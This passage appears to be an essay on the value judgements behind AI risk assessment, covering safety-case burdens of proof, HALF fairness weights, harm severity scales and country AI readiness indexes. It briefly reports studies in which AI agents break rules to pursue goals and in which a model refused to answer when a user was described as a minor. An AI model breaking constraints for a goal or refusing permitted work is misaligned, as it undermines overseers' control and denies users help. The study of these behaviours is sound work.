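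Under the decision rule, demanding certainty that a system is safe means setting the line at a 0% chance of danger, which makes sense only if blocking a safe system does no harm. Releasing a model unless it is at least 95% likely to be dangerous implies that a needless delay is 19 times as bad as a dangerous release. Neither assumption is plausible for a system that might help someone kill thousands of people. If a catastrophe is much worse than a delay, developers should bear the burden of proving that the chance of danger is below a stated line.

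American practice does not follow a stated threshold for either allowing or blocking a release. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline, so models would be approved by default if the agency was understaffed. In August ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria".

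Putting the burden on developers also affects how they look for evidence. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear it but worries that researchers who have to write a safety case will look for reasons to call the model safe. He also expects that a company unable to make a good case would release the model anyway. He would rather have companies publish the strongest evidence on both sides and let outsiders review it. He acknowledges the serious counterargument that companies can avoid looking for bad news. A company with little evidence either way could report that it found no compelling evidence of risk, which would seem to permit it to continue, even though the same lack of evidence would seem like a reason to stop if it had to show that the model was safe.

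Greenblatt's worry has a precedent. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who led a review of the loss, recalled that the aircraft's safety case had produced a lot of paperwork calling it safe but had missed obvious risks (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the safety case's faults.

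Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI could go the same way, since they mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its dangers at every stage of design, and tests are only part of the evidence. This is a fair criticism of the misuse case, which begins with an assistant that is already dangerous and covers only the safeguards around it. A developer could strengthen the case by showing what it did during training to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

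### Safe because its predecessor was?

Developers can avoid much of this work by arguing that a new model is as safe as the last one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. People have used two earlier versions of a system safely for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on safety tests, so the developer infers that it is safe too. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that such arguments often leave unstated whether anyone had ever shown the earlier system to be safe.

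A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model with a 10% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year would still get through its first year without one 90% of the time. An earlier model may also have been harmless because it wasn't capable enough to help anyone. A more capable model could refuse just as many harmful requests and still be far more dangerous, because each answer that got through would give an attacker a better chance of success.

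Developers also cannot assume that safety carries over from one version of a model to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families in 40 scenarios that gave them an incentive to break rules in pursuit of a goal. Violations became less common in five families and more common in four. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often against newer GPT and Claude models than against their predecessors, but less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

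Comparisons can still show that an update has made a model worse, and estimating marginal risk requires them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model anyone can download adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, although users may later weaken its protections by retraining it.

Even the misuse safety case relies on a comparison of this kind. Clymer and colleagues suggest that safeguards should reduce a dangerous assistant's risk to that of a less capable assistant without safeguards. The developer can use this comparison to choose T, but only by assuming that the weaker assistant's risk was acceptable. A developer that released the weaker assistant without asking how many expected deaths a year would be too many still has to answer that question.

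## Scoring models by the severity of harm

The misuse safety case could measure harm in deaths because it dealt with one kind of catastrophe. Someone who compares models for general use has no such unit. A biased model might harm patients, job applicants and people looking for a film, and nobody can add those harms together without deciding how bad each one is.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, built a fairness score for language models around that decision. HALF stands for Harm-Aware LLM Fairness. It sorts nine uses of AI into three bands and gives the more harmful bands more weight:

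| Band | Weight | Domains | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment, mental health assessment | 6 |
| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation | 3 |
| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general-purpose chatbots | 3 |

The band depends on three criteria. The first is whether anyone can reverse the harm. The harm from a late cancer diagnosis may be permanent, while a pupil who gets a poor explanation will have other teachers who can correct it. The second is whether the use mainly affects vulnerable people, such as patients in a mental health crisis. The third is whether the harm comes at once or builds up slowly, as when a recommender keeps narrowing what someone sees.

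Mekky and colleagues assigned the bands themselves. They drew on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, World Health Organization guidance on medical AI and American guidance on hiring discrimination, but they report no survey of patients or job applicants.

Most of the tests change a person's described identity and check whether the model's answer changes. In the recruitment test, the researchers paired 500 CVs with job adverts and added phrases such as "Arab female" to otherwise identical CVs. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its hiring decision in 9% of cases, and the smallest of the three LLaMA models did so in 37%. The other models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all eight, but the same questions about scoring remain.

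### What a score means

HALF converts each test result to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing the model with the average of all eight models. A model with average bias gets 0.5. An overall score of 60 out of 100 therefore means a model is somewhat less biased than average, but all eight could still be too biased to use.

The conversion also hides how large the differences are. In one medical test, changing a patient's gender or ethnicity shifted accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points for the best model and 1.8 for the worst. In another, which adds misleading hints to exam questions, the best model lost 1.9 points and the worst 14.4. The gap between best and worst is about twelve times as large in the second test, but the gap in HALF scores is nearly the same.

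Defining fairness is another value judgement. In the legal test, models predict which human rights a European court found violated. When the researchers grouped cases by the country accused, GPT-4.1 scored 60 out of 100 on average and 54 for the group it served worst. LLaMA 3B averaged 14, with similarly low scores for every group. HALF rates LLaMA 3B as fairer, with a score of 0.78 compared with 0.33 for GPT-4.1. An assessor who cared most about results for the worst-served group would rank GPT-4.1 higher.

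### Changing the weights

The overall score is a weighted average of the twelve dataset scores:

HALF = 100 × (sum of weight × score) / (sum of weights)

The table recalculates the total for the top three models under different choices. The second row differs slightly from the published totals of 60.7, 58.5 and 57.9 because the published dataset scores are rounded.

| Choice | Claude 4 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
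|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | **60.9** | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| HALF's weights, 3:2:1 | **60.5** | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Steeper weights, 9:3:1 | 60.0 | **61.3** | 58.6 |
| 3:2:1, counting each domain once | **58.7** | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| 3:2:1, with chatbots moved to the severe band | **61.9** | 57.4 | 56.5 |

HALF's default weights imply that bias in hiring is only one and a half times as bad as bias in recommending films. Someone who finds that ratio too low might weight each severity band three times as heavily as the one below. o4-mini would then replace Claude 4 in first place, because it does better on the severe tests, though worse on the rest.

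The fourth row removes the extra weight that domains get from having more than one dataset. Medicine and mental health have two datasets each, so each counts twice as much as law or recruitment. Chatbots also have two, so this "mild" domain counts as much as education, a "moderate" one. If each domain counts once, o4-mini drops from second place to third.

Mekky and colleagues report a much larger effect from weighting. Claude 4 scores 76.3 without weights, and GPT-4.1 falls from second place to fourth when they add them. But for all eight models, the unweighted figure matches the score on a single chatbot dataset rather than the average of the twelve scores, so the column is probably a mistake. With a true average, GPT-4.1 comes fifth with or without the weights.

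### Ordering harms and measuring them

Saying that a severe harm is three times as bad as a mild one requires much more information than saying that it is worse, because it measures the harms instead of only ordering them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew this distinction between types of scale. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, like finishing places in a race, where first beats second by an unknown margin. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful. Multiplication makes sense only on a ratio scale, which is a kind of cardinal scale used for quantities such as weight or probability.

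Many organisations grade each risk for severity and likelihood, often using a grid called a risk matrix, and multiply the two ordinal grades, so a risk with severity 4 and likelihood 2 scores 8. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that the numbers are only labels, so multiplying them makes no more sense than multiplying the words "high" and "moderate".

Suppose the city with the housing tool scores two risks by multiplying a severity grade by a likelihood grade. Severity grades 1 to 4 stand for roughly 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people harmed, and likelihood grades 1 to 4 stand for a yearly chance of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. A software fault that would drop 1,000 people from the waiting list has a 5% chance and scores 4 × 2 = 8. A faulty data transfer that would drop 100 people has a 10% chance and scores 3 × 3 = 9. The city fixes the data transfer first,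 although the software fault is expected to harm 50 people a year and the data transfer only 10.

If the city had numbered the same four severity grades 1, 2, 4 and 8, the products would have been 16 and 12, and it would have fixed the software first. Both sets of numbers put the grades in the same order. Multiplying the numbers assumes that the spacing between them is also right, which nobody has shown.

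Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox. An American military standard would rate a leak of ten pounds of fuel once a week as a high risk and a leak of one ounce five times an hour as a medium risk, even though the second leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

Krisper recommends replacing grades with estimated quantities and ranges of uncertainty. This works for fuel, but there is no scale for comparing an unfair job rejection with a missed suicide risk. Researchers could usefully ask people how they would trade one against the other, but the answers would still be value judgements.

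Fortunately, an order alone can settle a good deal. Suppose we accept only that severe harms matter at least as much as moderate ones, and moderate ones at least as much as mild ones. We can then add up a model's HALF scores for the severe datasets, for the severe and moderate datasets together, and for all twelve. If one model is ahead of another on all three totals, no weights that respect the order can reverse the result. Claude 4, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each beat the other five models in this way. Claude 4 and o4-mini do not beat each other:

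| Total of dataset scores | Claude 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.57 | **3.86** |
| Severe and moderate | **5.45** | 5.31 |
| All | **7.31** | 6.66 |

A buyer could therefore rule out five models without deciding how much worse a severe harm is than a less severe one. Only the choice among the top three might require that decision.

### Severity according to who suffers

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) set out to assess harm from the point of view of the people affected, because most risk assessments take the company's. They used records from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In March and April 2024, invited experts read the records and noted what kind of harm each incident involved and who suffered it, producing 816 annotations.

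Severity scores are based on a ranking of nine affected groups. Artists are at the bottom, workers and users are in the middle, and vulnerable groups, the public sector and the general public are at the top. A type of harm scores highly if it mostly affects the top groups. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85 out of 1, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

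This method scores harm according to who is hurt, regardless of how severe the injury is. An artist's death would add less to the score for physical harm than a passer-by's bruise, because the method gives more weight to harm to the general public, which includes passers-by.

Vei and colleagues chose the ranking themselves, rather than leaving it to the experts or the people affected. They set it "for illustrative purposes only" and invite users to substitute their own, perhaps with help from affected communities. Political and economic harm could score anything from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on how the groups are ranked.

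Vei and colleagues also found that the order of harms barely changed when they randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times. This suggests that small disagreements about the order matter little, but the test doesn't cover larger ones, such as the view that harm to vulnerable groups is the worst kind and harm to government is among the least serious.

They argue that their method needs only an order of the groups and assumes nothing about the distances between them. However, the score is a rescaled average of the victims' ranks, and averaging treats every step between ranks as equal. Suppose one type of harm falls entirely on users, who rank sixth from the bottom, and another falls half on artists (1) and half on the general public (9). The averages are 6 and 5, so the first looks worse. If harm to the public were scored 20 instead of 9, the second would average 10.5 and look worse,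 although the order of the groups would be the same.

### Grades without a total

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) avoids this problem by not calculating a total. It takes three criteria from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects, and which groups) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right). It adds likelihood as a fourth.

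The researchers tested five models by having them write headlines for news articles about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Two of the researchers labelled 120 of the headlines. The rest were labelled by a keyword program whose labels matched theirs about 79% of the time. The researchers treated a headline that repeated or implied the claim without correcting it as the most serious failure.

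Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed in this way least often, in 14% of its headlines, and LLaMA 4 Maverick most often, in 25%. But when Claude failed, it mentioned the Haitians' ethnicity 73% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. Claude therefore did best on likelihood but worse than GPT-4o on scope, because its failures more often singled out the group that the false claim had targeted, and an average would have hidden this difference.

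The researchers then graded the risk to each right in words, although the objections to the AI Act's approach showed that people dispute whether rights can be graded at all. For access to information, they rated scale as medium, scope as high and likelihood as medium. For freedom of thought, they rated scale as high, scope as medium and likelihood as high. Both harms are hard to remedy, because many people read a headline and never see a correction.

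Verbal grades can be as arbitrary as numerical ones. Overall, 18.5% of headlines failed to correct the claim, which the researchers rated as a medium likelihood. They rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although the models significantly exaggerated an article's political slant in only 3% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. More frequent mentions of ethnicity may explain the higher grade, but the researchers give no cut-off between medium and high. A newsroom choosing a model would also have to decide for itself whether fewer failures make up for more harmful ones.

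### Are rough weights better than none?

The best argument for HALF's weights is that an unweighted average is also a value judgement. It counts a biased film recommendation as heavily as a biased assessment of suicide risk, and hardly anyone believes that they matter equally. *Measuring What Matters*, a review of nearly 800 measures used in AI ethics, found that many have little connection to where people experience harm. A rough 3:2:1 weighting at least makes that connection. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their bands and weights contain value judgements, and advise users to set their own. Rankings of countries use the same arithmetic, but their weights are often harder to justify.

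A more serious objection is that a domain label covers very different cases. HALF puts general chatbots in the mild band partly because users "do not treat responses as authoritative". Yet *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) notes that millions of people ask such models for personal advice about health and money. In that study of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, evaluators who knew the user's circumstances gave the same answers significantly lower safety ratings than evaluators who did not. A later version, *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026), adds that the problem remains, especially for vulnerable users, when people mention the kind of details they would realistically disclose.

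Harms within the severe band also differ in severity. In one mental health test, LLaMA 8B's accuracy fell by 6 points when the prompt described the writer as an adult and by 35 points when it described a minor, mostly because the model refused to answer. HALF averages these results and gives them a single weight of 3.

Mekky and colleagues partly allow for such differences. They would move translation to the severe band if a hospital used it for patient instructions, and would do the same for a chatbot that gave medical advice. A hospital could go further by looking only at the medical tests rather than the overall score, and by asking for separate results for children and other patients at particular risk.

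## The Government AI Readiness Index: what a country should be ready for

A hospital that distrusts HALF's overall score can look at the medical tests alone, but people rarely read country rankings that carefully. Ministers and newspapers mostly quote only the rank, which depends on what the ranking's makers think a country should be ready for.

Oxford Insights, a British firm that helps governments improve public services, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, one of the best-known rankings. The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. The United States comes first with 88.36, France second with 80.81 and the United Kingdom third with 77.75. The current version, from January 2026, replaced a December version that contained errors.

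### A new question

Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". The publisher also rebuilt the index, which went from 40 indicators in three pillars to 69 in six.

Iida and colleagues give three reasons for the new question. First, better public services are only one way for people to benefit from AI, and a government can also buy AI, build it or promote it in the wider economy. Second, the benefits aren't inevitable, so a government also has to limit harms and manage the transition. Third, the governments that read the index want broad, practical advice.

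The first two reasons depend on a view of what governments are for. Someone who favours a limited state could say that a government is ready enough if it runs its own services well and leaves industry alone. The third reason is weaker, because the readers it refers to are the governments being ranked, and a question that suits them may not be the one their citizens would choose. The publisher has also supported many of these governments, according to its chief executive, though nothing suggests that clients get better marks.

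Iida and colleagues are partly open about this. They call the framework "normative", meaning that it sets out what governments should think about, and add that there are many paths to readiness. A government may pass an AI law, for instance, or rely on voluntary guidance. The scores give this some support. Japan, which has relied mainly on guidance, gets 80 for governance, not far below the 91 of South Korea, which has passed a law. But the index applies the same weights to every country, so a government whose strengths lie in the lightly weighted pillars can't rank as high.

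### Six ideas of good government

Each pillar implies an idea of what a good government does:

| Pillar | Weight | What it covers | A good government... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | A clear national plan for AI, resources to carry it out, international cooperation | plans ahead |
| Governance | 15% | Principles that protect rights and society, and structures to apply them | sets rules and follows them |
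| AI infrastructure | 25% | Dependable computing power; good data that flows securely, including across borders | secures supplies |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | Testing AI on public problems, expanding what works, online services | modernises itself |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | A mature AI industry, skilled people, wide use of AI | builds up industry |
| Resilience | 10% | Managing social, economic, environmental and security risks | protects people from disruption |

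The report does not state these weights, but they reproduce its published totals for the United States, France, the United Kingdom and others to within a hundredth of a point. UCLA's *Data Critique*, a commentary on the 2024 data, describes three equally weighted pillars that year: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Although the new question covers more than government, the weight on pillars that mostly concern government action has risen from a third to half.

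The other half goes to infrastructure and industry, which makes a large difference to Estonia's rank. Estonia scores 99.6 for public sector adoption, the highest in the world, along with 96 for policy capacity and 90 for governance. But it scores only 54 for infrastructure and 46 for development and diffusion, and comes 21st. China scores 49 for public sector adoption, behind more than 90 countries, including Bhutan and Uganda, but comes 8th because it does much better than Estonia on the two heaviest pillars. Someone who mainly wants a government that can run a good benefits office would put Estonia first, and the index's old question was closer to that concern.

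Some of the pillars also measure less than their names suggest. Switzerland gets 39 for policy capacity and Rwanda 73, which probably reflects published AI plans more than the skill of Swiss officials. Iida and colleagues write that their measures capture whether governments uphold people's rights and freedoms, but Saudi Arabia scores 93 for governance and China 91, while Finland scores 84 and Canada 77. The governance pillar seems to measure mainly whether a country has rules and institutions for AI. Those scores would be very surprising if it measured how easily people can defend their rights against the state.

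A weighted average also lets a country offset weak protection of rights with strong infrastructure. By contrast, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) separately assesses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks and applies the result as a penalty to the country's final score.

### Whom a high score serves

Choosing indicators involves further value judgements, because each one measures something that benefits different people. UCLA's list of sources for the 2024 edition includes the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Having several of these machines in a country helps scientists and companies that train large models. It might do nothing for a person waiting for public housing, whose city could use an ordinary server to rank applicants.

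Another source was the World Economic Forum's survey of business executives, which fed into four of the ten groups of indicators, including the one on how adaptable a government is. Executives know a lot about whether regulation is slow or unpredictable, but they are less likely to know whether a claimant can get a wrong decision reversed. They may also see a rule as red tape when the claimant sees it as protection. The 2024 edition of the index included some data on ordinary people's internet access, but UCLA points out that it left out things that are hard to measure, such as whether the public accepts AI.

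The 2025 edition puts more emphasis on risk. Iida and colleagues link the Pacific region's fairly good resilience score to Australia and New Zealand, which have both set up AI safety institutes and joined an international network of them. Kenya, the network's only member from Sub-Saharan Africa, scores 71 for resilience, ahead of Finland on 62. A safety institute could benefit everyone in a country if it finds dangers in time. But a government can join a network without protecting anyone, and membership is much easier to count than dangers found.

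### Rising up the table

Governments quickly publicised the December results. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation ran the headline *+14 spots in a year* (2025). Egypt's communications minister said his country's climb from 65th to 51st reflected the success of its efforts, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Cambodia's telecommunications ministry called a rise from 145th to 118th "remarkable progress", as AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) reported. Kazakhstan's AI ministry highlighted a 16-place gain, which The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* called a significant improvement.

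Newspapers use the ranks to criticise governments too. Nasha Niva ran an article titled *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking*. In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* reported that the country had dropped from 3rd to 8th while China had risen from 23rd to 6th. It mentioned that the index's publisher had significantly revised the framework, but still treated the fall as a sign of what Korea needed to fix.

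All of these comparisons use ranks based on different questions. A country's position can change because the country changed, the method changed, or researchers found better evidence, and readers can't tell from the ranks alone which of these happened.

The method seems to have mattered a great deal. Middle East AI News noted that only four of the top ten countries in the Middle East and Africa had raised their scores since 2024. The new scale is probably harder to score well on, since the other six are unlikely to have become less ready for AI in a year when Gulf states were investing heavily in it. The ranks are not comparable across the two years either, because the new scale is easier for a country with a new AI strategy and few AI companies than for one with the opposite profile.

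Egypt, for example, scored 100 for policy capacity, which is now a pillar of its own. If it had scored 73, like the United Arab Emirates, and kept all its other scores, it would have come 60th. Some of its 14-place rise may well be real, since Egypt published a second national AI strategy in early 2025. But its total rose only from 55.6 to 57.5, and nobody can say how many of those places it would have gained under the old method.

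The publisher could answer that question by scoring one year's data both ways. Statistical agencies often do something similar when they revise a price index, so that users can link the old series to the new one. This would be better than never changing the index's question, because AI has changed a lot since the first edition, and an index that kept its old question just to make scores comparable over time would become steadily less useful.

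### The January correction

The December ranks were also wrong. A note in the January report says that the earlier version included incorrect scores and rankings, without explaining the error. The year and the pillars were the same in both versions, so the changes between them tell us nothing about the countries:

| Country | 2024 edition | 2025 edition, December version | 2025 edition, January version |
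|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| China | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| Ukraine | 54 | 40 | 41 |
| Philippines | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Egypt | 65 | 51 | 52 |
| Kazakhstan | 76 | 60 | 58 |
| Cambodia | 145 | 118 | 118 |

South Korea is now ahead of China, so the Korean headline no longer holds. China's score rose from 75.55 to about 76.3, but it lost two places because other countries gained more. Judging by the December ranks in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025), Vietnam rose from 57th to 45th and Taiwan fell from 26th to 31st. The Philippines' governance score rose from 70.84 to 83.34. One of Cruz's interviewees had used the December scores to identify the country's strengths and weaknesses.

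The text of the corrected report still gives the Philippines' rise as seven places. That was correct for the December rank, but the rank in the corrected table makes it thirteen.

Even without errors, small differences in rank would mean little. Less than one point separates the Netherlands in 4th place from China in 8th, and a modest change to the weights could reorder them. If all six pillars counted equally, China would come 12th.

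Reports that used the corrected figures could still mislead. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* gave Kazakhstan's correct rank of 58th but called it a sizeable jump from 72nd in the 2023 edition, although that edition used the old question. Ukraine's ministry also presented 99.63% as the level of digitalisation of government services. This may be a score for one part of a pillar, since the January table gives Ukraine 80 for public sector adoption as a whole. Either way, an index score of 99.63 does not mean that 99.63% of government services are online.

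The ranks are more informative when readers deliberately compare indexes that measure different things. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) covers nine indexes, including one on AI preparedness and another on AI and democratic values. TelecomLive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* compared India's 27th place in the Government AI Readiness Index with its place in the top three of a Stanford University index, which gives credit for talent, research and start-ups. Both results could be right, and together they suggest that India's industry is ahead of its public administration. This is more useful to an Indian minister deciding what to do next than a rise or fall of ten places would be.

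### Measuring China from outside

Iida and colleagues warn that China's rank probably understates its abilities, because the Chinese government reveals little about its AI projects, outsiders have limited access to data on how organisations use AI, and Chinese technology companies work largely apart from Western platforms and standards. They think the gap between China and the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranks suggest. They also write that China's rise reflects a growing body of evidence, so part of the jump from 23rd may be due only to researchers having more information.

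They deserve credit for saying this plainly, but the same problem must affect other countries. In 2024 the publisher filled most gaps in the data with the average for countries of similar income in the same region, so part of a country's score could reflect its neighbours' data. It left out seven countries because more than half of their data was missing. The 2025 edition ranks all seven, including North Korea, at 167th. UCLA warns that countries with incomplete data are easily marginalised.

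Deciding whether missing evidence should lower a score is a value judgement. If the aim is to measure what a government can do, secrecy is a source of error, and the publisher should give China a range of possible ranks. Secrecy might deserve a low score if the aim is to measure whether AI benefits the public, because people can't challenge a system they don't know about. The choice could greatly affect China's score for public sector adoption, its weakest pillar. If better evidence raised that score from 49 to South Korea's 79, China would move from 8th place to 3rd, almost level with France.

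## The OECD.AI Index: what weights do to a ranking

China would have come 12th instead of 8th in the Government AI Readiness Index if all six pillars had counted equally. Weights can have this effect in any composite index, including the OECD.AI Index, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in February 2026. So far the index covers only OECD members, which are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD describes it as a way for policymakers to find strengths and gaps, and says it is "not intended as a country ranking", but anyone who has the scores can use them to rank countries.

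### A standard that governments agreed

The index measures how far countries have implemented the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. The Recommendation contains ten principles. Five of them are values that AI should respect. The French parliamentarian Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, lists these as inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. The other five are policy recommendations to governments, and each corresponds to one component of the index:

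- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive environment in which AI can develop
- shaping governance and policy that support AI and work across borders
- building people's skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
- cooperating internationally on trustworthy AI

Building the index around the policy recommendations was a value judgement. An early project page, OECD's *AI Index*, described a framework based on all ten principles, which would assess whether AI policies were innovative, trustworthy and beneficial to "people and planet". Concentrating on policy has a good practical reason, because a government controls its research budget much more directly than it controls whether a private landlord's software treats tenants fairly. But a country can follow much of what the recommendations say and still have AI systems that violate the values.

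The OECD acknowledges some of these limits, stating that the index does not measure overall AI readiness or digital maturity and that it uses AI-specific data wherever possible. A country with excellent schools and courts therefore gets credit for them only if they show up in such data.

Governments agreed to the Recommendation before the OECD began to measure them against it, so members can't complain that a private firm invented the standard, as they could with the Government AI Readiness Index. But a standard that dozens of governments can accept may leave out things their citizens care about.

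### Putting indicators on one scale

The OECD (2026) technical paper covers 28 indicators and the steps that turn them into a composite: harmonising the data, filling in missing values, normalising, weighting and aggregating. The index's overview page names the components but gives no weights or formula, so a minister who reads only that page can't tell how much research counts compared with skills.

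Normalising means putting indicators with different units, such as dollars and numbers of people, on a common scale. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe the most common method, called min–max:

score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest-scoring country gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1, or 100 on a 100-point scale. Setting the scale by the lowest and highest scores can change which country ranks first.

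Suppose an index averages a training score and a research score, which is based on the number of AI researchers per million people. That number ranges from 100 to 500 across countries. Country P has 300, which gives it a research score of 50, and country Q has 200, which gives it 25. P scores 40 for training and Q scores 55, so P leads by 45 to 40. A new country with 1,100 researchers per million then joins the index. P's research score falls to 20 and Q's to 10. If the training scores stay the same, Q now leads by 32.5 to 30, although nothing has changed in either country.

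This could matter for the OECD.AI Index, because the OECD plans to extend it to more countries. An index maker can avoid the problem by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example by giving full marks for 500 researchers per million people. The index maker then has to decide how many researchers are enough, which is a value judgement.

The main alternative to min–max is standardisation, which subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. All indicators then have the same spread. Paruolo and colleagues warn that standardisation may work badly when a few countries have extreme values, and that it makes scores harder to compare over time if the average and spread change from year to year.

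### Can strength make up for weakness?

Consider two more invented countries and an index with two pillars, research and skills. Country A scores 90 for research and 30 for skills. Country B scores 58 for both. Which country is doing better depends on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | A | B | How far strength offsets weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | **60** | 58 | One point of research makes up for one point of skills |
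| Average, 40% research and 60% skills | 54 | **58** | It takes 1.5 points of research to make up for one point of skills |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 52 | **58** | The weaker a score is, the harder it is to offset |
| Lowest score | 30 | **58** | Nothing makes up for the weakest score |

With a weighted average, A leads only if research has more than about 47% of the weight. If *w* is the weight on research, A's total is 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*), which is above B's 58 when *w* is above 28/60. Lowering the weight on research slightly, from 50% to 45%, puts B ahead.

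The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. It favours balanced scores, because an extra point raises the mean more when it is added to the lower score. For country A, one extra point for skills raises the mean about as much as three extra points for research. Even a research score of 100 would raise A's overall score only to about 55, so A could not overtake B without improving its skills. If the geometric mean is weighted, A leads only when research has more than about 60% of the weight.

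Facts about the two pillars can inform the choice of rule, although statistics can't show which rule is right. If a country with few skilled workers can hire them from abroad, research and skills are partly interchangeable and an arithmetic mean makes sense. But if workers who lose their jobs to AI have nowhere to retrain, a new laboratory does little for them, which is a reason to limit how much a high research score can offset a low skills score. In 2010 the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, partly so that a good result in one area would no longer fully make up for a bad one in another.

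If a country scores zero on any pillar, the geometric mean makes its total zero. Min–max scaling always gives the lowest country on each pillar a zero, even if it is only slightly behind the rest. Index makers can avoid this by starting the scale at, say, 1 or 10 instead of 0, but the starting point then affects how much a low score on one pillar reduces the total.

### Weight and influence

Paruolo and colleagues show that pillars with equal weights often have unequal effects on the ranking, because a pillar's effect also depends on how much countries differ on it and how closely it is related to the other pillars.

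Suppose research scores vary widely between countries, with a standard deviation of 20, while skills scores are close together, with a standard deviation of 5. The two pillars are uncorrelated, which means that a country's research score gives no clue to its skills score. The variance of the equally weighted average is then

(20² + 5²) / 4 = 106.25

Research contributes 100 of this, or 94%. Skills officially make up half of the index, but a country's rank depends almost entirely on research. To give both pillars the same influence, the index maker would have to weight research at 20% and skills at 80%.

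The Global AI Index from the technology industry association WITSA (2026) scores 128 economies on seven pillars. The pillars on which countries have converged do the least to separate them.

Correlation has a similar effect. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a university dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work. She standardises the scores so that all three vary by the same amount, then weights them equally. Teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to either. Publications alone then explain 23% of the variation in total scores, and teaching alone explains 66%. The figures for all three add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap. By this measure, the dean's equal weights make teaching almost three times as important as publications.

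The dean could correct this by giving publications 46% of the weight and the other two 27% each. But weights can't produce every pattern of influence. If she wanted teaching to matter three times as much as administration, she would fail even if she gave administration no weight. People with high administration scores also tend to teach well, so they would still tend to have high totals, and administration would appear about half as influential as teaching.

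The general measure that Paruolo and colleagues recommend is

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

where *y* is the total score, *x* is the score on one pillar, E is an average and V is a variance. To see what it means, imagine sorting countries into groups with the same skills score and working out the average total for each group. If those averages differ a lot compared with the totals of individual countries, skills have a strong influence. The measure also works when the relationship between a pillar and the total is not a straight line.

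Paruolo and colleagues applied it to six indices, including two university league tables and the Human Development Index. The stated weights hardly ever matched the indicators' influence. In most cases, correlations between the indicators meant that no set of weights could have produced the stated importance.

This does not always mean that the weights are wrong. Suppose every country prepared its workers equally well. Skills would then have no influence on the ranking, whatever their weight, but they would matter just as much to workers. In a weighted average, the weights set how many points of research make up for one point of skills. An index maker who has thought about that trade-off need not change it just because countries have similar skills scores. But a government that reads "50% skills" may wrongly expect the ranking to reflect skills as much as research. Publishing the weights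 and the measured influence side by side would prevent this misunderstanding.

### Varying every choice at once

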